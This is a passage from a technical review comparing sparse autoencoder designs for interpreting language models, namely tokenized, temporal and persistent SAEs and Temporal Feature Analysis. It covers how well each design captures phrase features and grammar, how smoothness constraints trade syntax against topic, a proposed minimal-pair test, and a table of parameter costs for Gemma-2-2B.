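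In Pythia-160M, the median coefficient was about 0.13, and when all features shared one coefficient, its trained value was about 0.04. Most features therefore have very little memory. Examples from the half with the lowest coefficients include "all of" and "U.S. Pat. No.", while a feature for cosmology in Gemma-2-2B had a coefficient of 0.92. The researchers chose these examples from features with accurate explanations, so the examples don't show how common phrase features are.

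Phrase features remain in this design, but they don't clearly become easier to interpret. Automatic explanations of the fast features scored 0.93 in Pythia and 0.89 in Gemma, compared with 0.91 and 0.87 for all features in a comparable ordinary SAE. Neither these scores nor the coefficient can reliably show whether a feature needs an earlier word, because a feature for every "to" and one for "need to" can both last for a single token. The lookup table separates single words from phrases more directly than temporal designs, which separate topics from local patterns.

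The memory also changes what it means for a feature to stay active. Bhalla and colleagues found features that kept firing after the text switched to an unrelated passage. Their encoder processes each vector separately, so the model's own vectors must still have contained something that activated those features. In a Persistent SAE, a state can continue just because the SAE carries it forward. The activation $a_j^{(t)}$ shows whether the current vector still supports it.

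### Separating what the context predicts

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, explain what standard training leaves out by treating its sparsity penalty as a probability distribution over activations. If $z_t$ contains the activations at position $t$ and $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty, this distribution is

$$P(z_1,\ldots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \mathcal{R}(z_t)}$$

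Here $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, not a memory coefficient. Each position has its own factor, so under the formula, positions are independent and have about the same expected number of active features. The vectors in the two models studied did not fit these assumptions. They became more complex later in a text, and combinations of the previous 500 vectors could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

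Despite this mismatch, a standard SAE can still find features that stay active over many tokens, because the penalty doesn't force activations to be independent and each vector already contains information about its context. The problem is more likely to appear when a vector needs more active features than the SAE allows. Lubana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an accurate SAE must then use different sets of features for some very similar vectors.

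Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each vector into a part that attention over earlier vectors can predict and a new part at right angles to it. Only the new part has to be sparse. The reconstruction is

$$\hat a_t = W_{dec}\big(z^{\text{pred}}_t + z^{\text{novel}}_t\big) + b$$

A "need to" feature could disappear from the sparse activations in these autoencoders. At "to", the information that the previous word was "need" comes from the context, so much of it could enter the predictable part, leaving mainly "to" in the new part. A sparse feature for the phrase would be more likely if the model computed something from the two words together that the earlier vectors couldn't predict. Comparing both parts at "need to", "went to" and "need a" would show where the phrase information goes.

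Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable part correctly parses garden-path sentences and divides stories into events, while existing SAEs have difficulty with both. If so, this part contains information about grammar as well as topic. But it is dense, with many entries active at once, so a correct parse may not give a single feature that someone could label.

### Whether smoothness hides short grammatical events

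In many sentences, grammar doesn't fit the assumption that meaning changes slowly and syntax changes quickly. A clause boundary takes one token, but whether a subject is singular or plural can matter until a verb many words later. A feature for a plural subject might therefore end up in Bhalla and colleagues' high-level group even though it represents grammar. A feature for the boundary would probably end up in the low-level group, where someone studying only the smooth features would miss it.

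Moving a feature to another group doesn't remove it, but some evidence suggests that a stronger smoothness requirement makes syntax harder to find. In Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so tokens, rather than with its immediate neighbour. Probes using five features became 11 percentage points better at identifying the question and 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. Enlarging the high-level group to half the dictionary lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 8 points. This trade-off is what the objection predicts, although the probes didn't test clause boundaries directly.

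The Persistent SAE study provides clearer evidence that smoothing every feature equally loses information. It added memory to an ordinary SAE for Gemma-2-2B without retraining the encoder. The original SAE explained 73% of the variance in the model's vectors. This fell to 66% with a shared smoothing coefficient of 0.5 and to 33% with 0.9, even with a retrained decoder. It stayed at 73% when each feature had its own learned coefficient. Separate coefficients therefore avoid most of the loss, although total variance could hide the loss of a rare feature.

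The states of the slow features were very smooth, with scores of 0.03–0.05, but their activations scored 0.21–0.26 and were rougher than those of ordinary SAEs. If a slow feature fires sharply at a brief event, such as a comma between clauses, its state might show only a small step, so researchers should examine its activation too.

A minimal pair would test clause boundaries more directly. The invented texts "The keys that the man holds" and "She knows that the man holds" end with the same four words. In the first, the clause is probably complete and the main verb comes next, while in the second, "holds" still needs an object. Researchers could first train a probe on the model's vectors at "holds", using many such pairs, to check that the model represents this difference. They could then train the same SAE with values of $\alpha$ from 0 upwards. If features that distinguish the two cases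 move to the low-level group as $\alpha$ increases, smoothness has only relocated them. If they disappear from both groups, the SAE no longer shows a distinction that the model represents.

### Costs

The designs differ greatly in size. The table compares versions with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers. The lookup table's size is calculated from a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

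| Design | Parameters | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 75.5 million | None |
| Tokenized SAE | About 665 million | The current token |
| Temporal SAE | 75.5 million | Vectors from neighbouring tokens in pairs |
| Persistent SAE | 75.5 million, plus 16,384 coefficients | Whole sequences in order |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 1,112 million | Whole sequences and an attention layer |

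Looking up a token takes little computation, so the table added only 3–5% to training time in Dooms and Wilhelm's experiments. Their tokenized SAEs also reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6–10 times faster. But the 25% reduction in active features came from comparing SAEs of different sizes. Both had 12,288 features, and the table gave the tokenized SAE about three times as many parameters. An ordinary SAE with that many parameters would have about 37,000 features, which might have closed some of the gap.

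Temporal SAEs add no parameters, but each training example needs a second vector, so fewer examples fit in the same memory. Persistent SAEs barely increase the dictionary's size. They reconstructed Gemma's vectors about as well as a standard SAE when the decoder used every nonzero state. When it used only the 20 largest, they explained 69% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard SAE.

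*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which proposes a competing method, reports that Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62% of the variance despite being nearly 15 times the size of a standard SAE. Every design received about 500 million training tokens, and a much larger model might need more.

The most direct evidence is for the lookup table as a way to find phrase features. To limit its size, Dooms and Wilhelm suggest including only the most common tokens. A table for 10,000 tokens in Gemma-2-2B would need about 23 million parameters and could still cover most of the text, because common tokens make up so much of it.
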